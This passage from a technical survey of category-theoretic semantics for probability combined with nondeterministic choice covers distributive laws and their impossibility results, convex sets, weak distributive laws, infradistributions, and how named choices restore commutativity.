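Open choice and the even average both qualify for either role, so the theorem rules out laws from DP to PD, from PD to DP, from PP to PP and from DD to DD. The result for DD was new. Bartek Klin and Julian Salamanca had already ruled out a law for PP, where someone had earlier published an incorrect one.

A law from PD to DP would turn a set of distributions into a distribution over sets. We can rule it out by exchanging the roles of chance and choice in Plotkin's argument. We start with a set of two distributions, the even mixture of a and b and the even mixture of c and d. Merging c with a and d with b leaves only one distribution, which the unit law of P turns into an even mixture of {a} and {b}. By naturality, every set in the law's result for the original set lies inside {a, c} or {b, d}. If we instead merge d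 with a and c with b, the same reasoning puts every set inside {a, d} or {b, c}, so each has exactly one member. But merging b with a and d with c in the original set leaves the point distributions at a and c, which the unit law of D turns into the point distribution at {a, c}. This is a contradiction, because merging points can't turn a one-member set into {a, c}.

One could instead impose the opposite distributive equation, x ⊕ (y +ₚ z) = (x ⊕ y) +ₚ (x ⊕ z). Let m be x ⊕ y, so x ⊕ m = m. Since a nondeterministic choice between identical things changes nothing, x +ₚ m equals (x +ₚ m) ⊕ (x +ₚ m). Expanding the right-hand side gives x with weight p² and m with the remaining weight. Choosing x over m with probability 1/2 is therefore equivalent to choosing it with probability 1/4, then 1/16, and so on. *A Trustful Monad for Axiomatic Reasoning with Probability and Nondeterminism* (Affeldt,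 Garrigue and colleagues, 2020) reports that Klaus Keimel and Gordon Plotkin showed this equation makes all probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 indistinguishable.

Such collapses are easy to overlook. In 2011, Jeremy Gibbons and Ralf Hinze published laws for reasoning about programs with both kinds of choice. Together, these laws later turned out to be inconsistent, although Gibbons and Hinze's proofs didn't depend on the mistake. Affeldt and colleagues removed the law that caused the inconsistency and built the convex-set monad in the proof assistant Coq, which checked that the remaining laws have a model in which different probabilities stay different.

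### Convex sets and weak distributive laws

The obvious candidate for λ failed because merging before applying it and merging after gave different results, only one of which contained the even mixture of a and b. Using convex sets removes this difference, because a convex set that contains a and b also contains their even mixture. However, convex sets can't describe a choice between a and b by someone who can't randomise.

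Richard Garner's weak distributive laws give a systematic way to arrive at convex sets. Gabriella Böhm had studied what happens when one relaxes the unit laws, and Garner showed that one of the resulting notions suits monads of this kind. For DP and PD, a weak law keeps naturality, both flattening laws and the unit law of P, but drops the unit law of D. Goy and Petrişan (2020), in *Combining probabilistic and non-deterministic choice via weak distributive laws*, found one. Aristote (2025), in *Monotone weak distributive laws over the lifted powerset monad*, gives its formula, which amounts to

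λ(Φ) = all distributions of the form Σ Φ(S)·d_S, where each d_S is a distribution over S.

The chooser may pick a distribution over each set instead of a single member. For the even mixture of {a, b} and {c, d}, λ returns every distribution that gives {a, b} a total probability of 1/2. If {a, b} is certain, λ returns every distribution over {a, b}, whereas the unit law of D allowed only certainty of a and certainty of b. Plotkin's argument therefore no longer forces the members of R onto single points. The requirement from the unit law of P still applies, and R meets it because merging b with a and d with c turns every member of R into the even mixture of a and c.

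This λ needs the full powerset, because even a two-member set has infinitely many distributions over it. The full powerset also includes the empty set. If Φ gives the empty set positive probability, the chooser has nothing to pick there, so λ(Φ) is empty, consistent with the black-hole law.

One can derive this formula by extending D from functions to relations. Two distributions are related if some joint distribution has them as its marginals and gives weight only to related pairs. For the relation between sets and their members, such a joint distribution draws a set S according to Φ and a member of S, and λ(Φ) contains the distributions that the member can have. Aristote cites a 2026 result that a large class of monads, including D, has at most one weak law of this kind, so λ is the only one for D.

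Without the dropped unit law, wrapping a set H of distributions in an outer layer of certainty and flattening the result gives the convex hull of H instead of H. The chooser can pick any distribution over the members of H, and flattening averages them. Taking the hull twice gives the same result as taking it once, and the hull leaves only convex sets unchanged. Restricting the construction to convex sets therefore restores the missing law and yields a monad. This is the convex-set monad again, except that it also admits the empty set and convex sets without finitely many corners.

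Researchers can still use weak laws for much of what they use distributive laws for. *Combining Weak Distributive Laws* (2020) proves that weak laws justify up-to techniques, which are shortcuts for proving that two systems behave alike. *Traces via Strategies in Two-Player Games* (2025) uses the law for DP and PD as one of its tools for studying games.

### Keeping the branches apart

Varacca and Winskel kept finite sets but replaced probability distributions with indexed valuations. An indexed valuation is a collection of weighted points in which repeated points stay separate. Listing *a* twice with weight 1/2 each therefore differs from listing it once with weight 1, so x +ₚ x = x no longer holds.

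This blocks Plotkin's argument. Merging c with a and d with b now gives two separate entries for {a, b}, each with weight 1/2. The unit law doesn't apply because {a, b} is no longer a single entry with weight 1. The obvious candidate for λ, which picks one member from the set in each entry, becomes a distributive law.

A theorem that N. D. Gautam proved in 1957 explains why this equation causes the trouble. We can extend an operation from points to sets by applying it to every choice of one member from each set. An equation that holds for points still holds for sets if each variable occurs at most once on each side, and otherwise it can fail. The equation x +ₚ x = x fails because x occurs twice on the left side. For example, the even average of {0, 1} with itself is {0, 1/2, 1} rather than {0, 1}. The equations that remain for indexed valuations don't repeat a variable on either side, so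 they still hold for sets.

Each entry of an indexed valuation stands for a run of a program, and each point stands for an observable result. In the program that tossed a coin and then reset the value, both runs reach 0 but remain separate entries. The scheduler can therefore set the value to 0 after one run and to 1 after the other, and composition is associative again. Varacca and Winskel proved that indexed valuations describe exactly what schedulers can achieve if they see the whole history but never randomise. For schedulers that can randomise, the matching description is convex sets. Such a scheduler can still produce the even mixture of 0 and 1 when it no longer has access to the result of the first toss, because it can toss another coin.

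The drawback is that a program that tosses a coin and ignores the result differs from one that does nothing. Affeldt and colleagues warn that losing this equation can be a problem in some applications. Losing it would be a poor fit for beliefs, since dividing a possibility into two identical halves gives an agent no new information.

### Counting the options

One can also keep ordinary distributions and replace sets with multisets, which record how many times each member occurs. A distributive law then exists, although it runs in the opposite direction from the others in this section. It turns a multiset of distributions into a distribution over multisets by drawing once, independently, from each distribution.

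Researchers had long taken this law for granted, but Bart Jacobs was the first to describe it explicitly. *Multisets and Distributions*, by Kozen and Silva (2023), gives a simpler proof that starts with lists. If we draw one result from each distribution in a list, the probability of a particular list of results is the product of the individual probabilities. Forgetting the order of both lists gives the law for multisets, and they prove that the required equations carry over from lists to multisets.

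The number of copies matters when draws are independent. Let d be the even mixture of a and b. One copy of d gives {a} or {b}, with probability 1/2 each. Two copies give {a, a} with probability 1/4, {a, b} with probability 1/2 and {b, b} with probability 1/4. If we ignored repetition, both starting multisets would be the same set, {d}, but {a, b} would have probability 0 when calculated from one copy and 1/2 when calculated from two.

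This monad models a chooser who sees the result of every draw before choosing, so it satisfies the opposite distributive equation. The earlier argument that this equation erases probabilities also relies on x ⊕ x = x, which does not hold for multisets.

| Does this change the program? | Convex sets | Indexed valuations | Multisets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin and ignoring it | No | Yes | No |
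| Offering the same option twice | No | No | Yes |
| Adding an average of two existing options | No | Yes | Yes |

### Why infradistributions meet no obstruction

Infradistributions take the convex-set approach. Kosoy and Appel defined the monad's unit and flattening directly on functionals rather than by composing two monads, so their construction doesn't need a distributive law λ.

Plotkin's three merges cause no contradiction here. A fair coin that decides between total ignorance about {a, b} and total ignorance about {c, d} gives a payoff f the value

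½·min(f(a), f(b)) + ½·min(f(c), f(d)).

Merging c with a and d with b gives min(f(a), f(b)), which represents total ignorance about {a, b}. Merging d with a and c with b gives the same result. Merging b with a and d with c gives the average of f(a) and f(c), as it should. The proof relied on the difference between a set that contains only the point distributions at a and b and one that also contains their mixtures. Both sets have the same worst-case value, because the expected payoff of a mixture is never below both f(a) and f(b).

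Offsets add no obstruction either. They correspond to the two extra points, "full utility" and "none", and adding the same extra points to every space before applying a monad still gives a monad.

For crisp beliefs, the direct definition agrees with the composite given by a weak distributive law. Goubault-Larrecq proved in 2024 that his monad of superlinear previsions, which he had defined directly in 2007, is also the weak composite of worst-case choice from compact sets and continuous valuations. This holds on every topological space, and on compact metrizable spaces the normalised previsions are the crisp infradistributions.

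He also treated two other kinds of choice on narrower classes of spaces. Best-case choice gives functionals that record the highest value of each payoff. The other kind records both the lowest and the highest value. Its composite is a monad of pairs called forks, and this result holds for all compact Hausdorff spaces. Every composite turned out to be a monad he already knew. He ​presents this as a small result for the effort, but adds that it supports Garner's method.

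A follow-up paper, *Distributing Retractions, Weak Distributive Laws and Applications to Monads of Hyperspaces* (2025), relates such laws to retractions, which map a composite onto a smaller monad inside it, much as taking the convex hull maps sets onto convex sets. Aristote independently derived the law for compact Hausdorff spaces from a general criterion, which says that a law respecting inclusion between relations exists only if the monad preserves open maps. Most of the other cases Aristote checked fail this test, so the compact Hausdorff case is unusual.

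### When programs can fail or observe

A similar obstruction arises between probability and failure, even without nondeterministic choice. *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* (2025) studies the maybe monad, which adds a single point for failure. A distributive law would turn a distribution that includes some chance of failure into either an ordinary distribution or outright failure. The paper proves that conditioning on success, the natural candidate, doesn't give a distributive law. The only one that exists is the black-hole law, which treats any chance of failure as complete failure.

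If we condition on success whenever we combine steps of a process, the result can depend on which steps we combine first. Suppose a process has three steps. The first moves to u or v with equal probability. The second moves from u to z₁ or z₂ with equal probability, and from v to z₃. The third fails at z₁ and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. If we combine the last two steps first and condition on success, u leads to z₂ and v leads to z₃, so z₂ has probability 1/2. If we combine the first two steps first, z₁ and z₂ have probability 1/4 each and z₃ has probability 1/2. Conditioning on success then gives z₂ probability 1/3.

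Grouping the last two steps loses the information that u succeeds only half the time. Kosoy and Appel's update of a semidirect product keeps such information because the updated first stage multiplies the value at each x by α(x). Appel's inframeasures avoid the problem because they are not normalised.

Nondeterministic choice makes conditioning harder still. *noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) shows this with a programming language of the same name, whose programs can toss coins with known odds, make nondeterministic flips and condition on observations. Each program denotes a set of distributions, and a coin of any bias may resolve a nondeterministic flip, just as a scheduler may randomise under the convex-set monad. The language's inference algorithm finds the highest probability of a given result, conditional on all the observations succeeding.

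One example starts with a fair coin. After heads, the program returns "true" with probability 0.75. After tails, there is a free choice between two continuations. In the first, an observation succeeds with probability 0.5, and the program then returns "true" with probability 0.5. In the second, both probabilities are 0.05. Considered alone, the first continuation is better for "true". In the whole program, however, the first gives "true" a conditional probability of 0.5/0.75, or about 0.667, while the second gives 0.37625/0.525, or about 0.717. The second is better there because its observation usually fails, so nearly all the remaining runs come from heads.

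noDice therefore can't optimise each part of a program separately. This reversal occurs because conditioning divides by a different number for each way of resolving the choice. Kosoy and Appel's update divides every value by the same number, so it can't reverse a ranking, but it doesn't compute the conditional probability that noDice is after.

Trying every way to resolve the flips without randomising could take up to 2ⁿ calculations for a program with n flips. noDice instead compiles the program into a compact Markov decision process and searches that. This limits it to loop-free programs with finitely many values. In another example, a vehicle crosses a runway at a speed that may change at every step, and an imperfect sensor places it before the runway, then on it, then beyond it. noDice calculates a probability of at most about 3.6% that the vehicle is still on the runway.

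## Why the order of independent choices matters

Suppose a program tosses a fair coin and, in a separate step, receives a bit that nobody knows anything about. Neither step uses the other's result, so it seems that one could swap them. A monad is commutative if such a swap never changes the result. For a belief h about x and a belief k about y, this means that

h(x ↦ k(y ↦ f(x, y))) = k(y ↦ h(x ↦ f(x, y)))

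for every payoff f. Probability alone is commutative, because one can average over x and y in either order (Fubini's theorem). Nondeterministic choice alone is commutative too, since the lowest payoff over all pairs doesn't depend on which coordinate one minimises over first. The convex-set and infradistribution monads aren't: a bet that the coin matches the bit is worth 0 if the coin comes first and 1/2 if the bit does.

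Changing the definition of the sets wouldn't help. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, recall a short argument that open choice and a fair coin can never commute. Let p be 1/2. Commutativity would require

(s ⊕ t) +ₚ (u ⊕ v) = (s +ₚ u) ⊕ (t +ₚ v).

On the left the coin lands before the choice, and on the right it lands after. If the equation held, then

x ⊕ y = (x ⊕ y) +ₚ (x ⊕ y) = (x ⊕ y) +ₚ (y ⊕ x) = (x +ₚ y) ⊕ (y +ₚ x) = x +ₚ y,

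and an open choice would be the same thing as a fair coin. A distributive law doesn't avoid the problem. Indexed valuations and random multisets both come from distributive laws between commutative monads, and neither composite is commutative.

### What a non-commutative monad lacks

In a monoidal category, arrows compose side by side as well as end to end. One can draw them as boxes joined by wires. Under the interchange law, two boxes on separate wires can run in either order, so sliding boxes along their wires doesn't change the diagram's meaning.

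The Kleisli category of a commutative monad is monoidal. Without commutativity the category is only premonoidal, and a diagram that shows the coin and the bit side by side has no definite value. One can still draw diagrams in a premonoidal category by threading an extra wire through the boxes to fix their order, which *monoidal context theory* calls "adding runtime".

The theory of Markov categories, an axiomatic approach to probability, also does not apply to the convex-set monad. A Markov category is a symmetric monoidal category in which any value can be copied or discarded, and running a step and discarding its result is the same as not running it. Copying a result differs from running the step again. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) gives the example of a coin, where two throws can land on different sides but a copied result always matches the original.

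According to *Random Variables, Conditional Independence and Categories of Abstract Sample Spaces* (2025), the Kleisli category of any commutative, affine monad is a Markov category. Affine means that there is only one belief over a single point. The monad of crisp beliefs is affine but not commutative.

### Is the order a feature or a defect?

An infra-Bayesian agent wants a guarantee that holds even if the unknown part of the world reacts to what has already happened. If an opponent sees the coin before setting the bit, a value of 1/2 for the matching bet may be more than the agent gets. On this view the formula should depend on order, because an adversary who moves later knows more. The Bellman equation for infra-MDPs relies on this, since Murphy chooses afresh in every state. An agent that doesn't know whether the opponent can see the coin is also safer with the value 0, which is a valid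 lower bound in both cases. Liell-Cock and Staton accept that commutativity may matter less in program refinement, where a programmer will settle open choices later.

The case against letting the order matter is that many models have parts with no order between them. *Uncertainty in all its flavours* concludes that a commutative monad describes uncertainty about parts of the world, while a non-commutative one describes uncertainty only about the world as a whole.

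For example, suppose each of two sealed rooms contains a fair coin and an operator who looks at that coin and then sets a bit in some unknown way. One bet pays 1 if the first room's bit matches the second room's coin, and another pays 1 if the second room's bit matches the first room's coin. Neither operator can see the other room's coin, so each bet has an expected value of 1/2, and the two together have an expected value of 1.

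But if we run the first room and then the second, Murphy sets the second bit knowing the first coin, and the pair is worth only 1/2. Running the second room first also gives 1/2. Interleaving the four steps doesn't help either, because each bit would have to come after its own room's coin and before the other room's, and no sequence does that for both bits.

An order of choices can represent who knows what only if each chooser knows everything that earlier choosers knew. This assumption is reasonable for one environment reacting to one agent, but not for the two rooms, where the order-dependence is a defect.

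### Naming the choices

Liell-Cock and Staton fix this by naming every open choice. Two choices always have the same outcome if they share a name, but can differ otherwise. A program with k names then amounts to a list of 2ᵏ ordinary probability distributions, one for each way of setting the names to true or false. The setting is fixed before any coin lands, so only ordinary probability remains, in which independent steps commute. Taking every weighted average of the distributions on the list gives a convex set again.

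A graded monad keeps track of the names. Each computation has a label, called its grade, and chaining computations combines their grades. Here the grade is the set of names in use. Two steps run in sequence must use different names, and the combined program has the names of both.

Let x be the coin, y the bit, and a the name of the bit's choice. Whether a is set to 0 or 1, the coin matches the bit with probability 1/2, so the bet is worth 1/2 whichever line of the program comes first.

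To model an opponent who sees the coin, we use the name a₀ for the choice when the coin shows 0 and a₁ for the choice when it shows 1:

| Bit if the coin shows 0 (a₀) | Bit if the coin shows 1 (a₁) | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The worst case is now 0, as in the ordered product with the coin first. The modeller can use either reading of the order, but has to choose one explicitly. The example with two rooms also gets the right value. Each operator gets two names, one for each result of the coin in that room, and the pair of bets is worth 1.

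Unless open choices have names, ordinary rules for rewriting programs would erase the distinction between one choice made in advance and a separate choice in each branch. For example, a program might toss a fair coin and return red or green after heads, and red or blue after tails. In one version, a single open choice made in advance decides whether both branches return red or neither does. In the other, each branch has its own open choice. If the payoff is 0 for red, 10 for green and −10 for blue, the expected payoff is exactly 0 with the single choice but can be as low as −5 with separate choices.

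Commutativity lets us move the single choice after the toss. A standard rule for if-then-else then lets us move it into both branches, where it becomes two choices that look unrelated. Adding an unused choice to each branch and moving both choices back out turns one version into the other. The convex-set monad blocks this derivation because it isn't commutative. If choices have names, the two copies in the branches still share a name, so the derivation stops there and both rules can be kept.

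### Tighter bounds and their price

Liell-Cock and Staton prove that, for every composition, keeping the names until the end gives a convex set no larger than the one from composing convex sets at each step. Composing at each step can give a larger set because it allows a separate choice for every intermediate result, even where the original program had only one.

Liell-Cock and Staton have since built a programming language on this system, and one of their examples shows the difference. A robot starts at position 0 and makes two attempts to move forward one place, each of which succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. If each attempt has one name, the chance that the robot ends at position 1 is between 0.18 and 0.48. Backward induction gives a range from 0.15 to 0.60, because it lets the second attempt's chance of success depend on whether the first succeeded. The narrower range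 is correct only if there is no such dependence, which is an assumption about the robot that doesn't follow from the theorem.

Names also make calculation harder. Backward induction can minimise in each branch separately, but a name that appears in several branches must have the same value in all of them. The language can try all 2ᵏ settings, but this soon becomes slow. Computing exact bounds is #P-hard in general (at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula). The language also offers a gradient search and a faster method based on interval arithmetic, which may give bounds that are too wide. For the single-choice program with red, green and blue, the interval method gives −5 to 5 instead of exactly 0.

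Sarkis and Zanasi restore the wiring diagrams in *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025) by giving each box extra wires for its open choices. They prove that a small language based on these diagrams is commutative and affine. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025) also uses named choices, in a theory of systems that change over time.

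### Why the names can't be dropped

The names of choices matter even when differently named programs describe the same convex set. For instance, setting a bit to a and setting it to the opposite of a both express total ignorance about the bit. But suppose a program sets y to a whatever the coin shows, and we replace a with its opposite only in the branch where the coin shows 1. The worst-case chance that y matches the coin falls from 1/2 to 0, because y now differs from the coin in both branches when a is 1.

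Liell-Cock and Staton proved that their system is maximal in this sense. Treating any more of its programs as equal would either equate programs with different convex sets or break the rules for combining them. The proof uses a test that can tell any two programs apart. The test tosses a fair coin, runs the program after heads, and reports the setting of the names after tails. Each setting produces its own corner of the convex set, and that corner shows what the program does under that setting.

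For programs with no inputs, forgetting the names gives exactly the finitely generated convex sets. This recovers the convex-set monad's functor but not its way of chaining steps. For programs with inputs, there are two ways to forget the names. If we count two programs as equal when, for each input, some possibly different renaming makes them match, we get the convex-set monad and lose commutativity. If the same renaming has to work for all inputs, the rule for if-then-else fails instead.

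The system covers finite outcome spaces and finitely many names, and Liell-Cock and Staton leave loops with an unbounded number of open choices for later work. The system also has no offsets, which can make order matter in Appel's unnormalised inframeasures even when Murphy has nothing to choose. Suppose one step has a 1/2 chance of ending the process with a payoff of 0, and another has a 1/2 chance of ending it with a payoff of 1. Whichever step ends the process first decides the payoff, so a later payoff of c is worth c/4 + 1/4 if the step that can end with 0 runs first, and c/4 + 1/2 if it runs second. Naming Murphy's choices wouldn't change this, because Murphy makes none here.

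### Could another product do the job?

The independent product of crisp beliefs is symmetric, and it gives the coin-and-bit bet a value of 1/2 and the pair of bets on the two rooms a value of 1. It therefore seems a good candidate for a monoidal product, but a monoidal product must also combine transitions and obey the interchange law. No product of infradistributions can meet these requirements if it treats ordinary functions in the usual way, applying each to its own coordinate.

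Suppose such a product existed, and h runs on one wire while another carries y unchanged. For a fixed y, the result must be h with y attached to every outcome, so if y comes from k, the result is the ordered product with y first. Similarly, running k beside a wire that carries x gives the ordered product with x first. The interchange law would require both ordered products to equal the product of h and k, but they differ for the coin and the bit.

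Another weakness of the independent product is that merging outcomes can change a bet's value even when the bet doesn't distinguish them. Suppose a spinner's probabilities for red, green and blue are (0.4, 0.6, 0), (0.6, 0, 0.4) or any mixture of the two, and a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet pays 1 on red with heads, or on any other colour with tails. The bet is worth 0.48 under the independent product, but only 0.4 if we merge green and blue before forming the product, because the coin no longer has to stay within its range given green and given blue separately.

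Researchers working on infra-Bayesianism have made several suggestions about monoidal structure, but none is a theorem. In 2023, Lynch proposed the free product of crisp beliefs as the basis for a structure like a Markov category, but with weaker rules for discarding. He withdrew the proposal the same day, after learning that the interchange law fails. The free product also turns two single distributions into a set of many distributions, so it wouldn't extend the usual product of probabilities.

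Kosoy's diagram notation covers all three products. A diagram stands for the set of joint distributions in which each kernel's output has an allowed distribution, given the values that arrows carry into it. For two separate beliefs, a diagram with no arrows gives the free product, an arrow one way gives an ordered product, and arrows both ways give the independent product. Kosoy expected the notation to have a natural description in category theory but did not know what it was.

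Appel suggested that the category of algebras of the inframeasure monad might be monoidal closed, which means roughly that it has a monoidal product and that the maps between two algebras also form an algebra. The product of □X and □Y should then be □(X×Y), and the maps between them should correspond to the lower semicontinuous infrakernels from X to □Y. Appel proved neither statement. The argument from the interchange law also applies here, so the suggested product can't work if it treats ordinary functions in the usual way.
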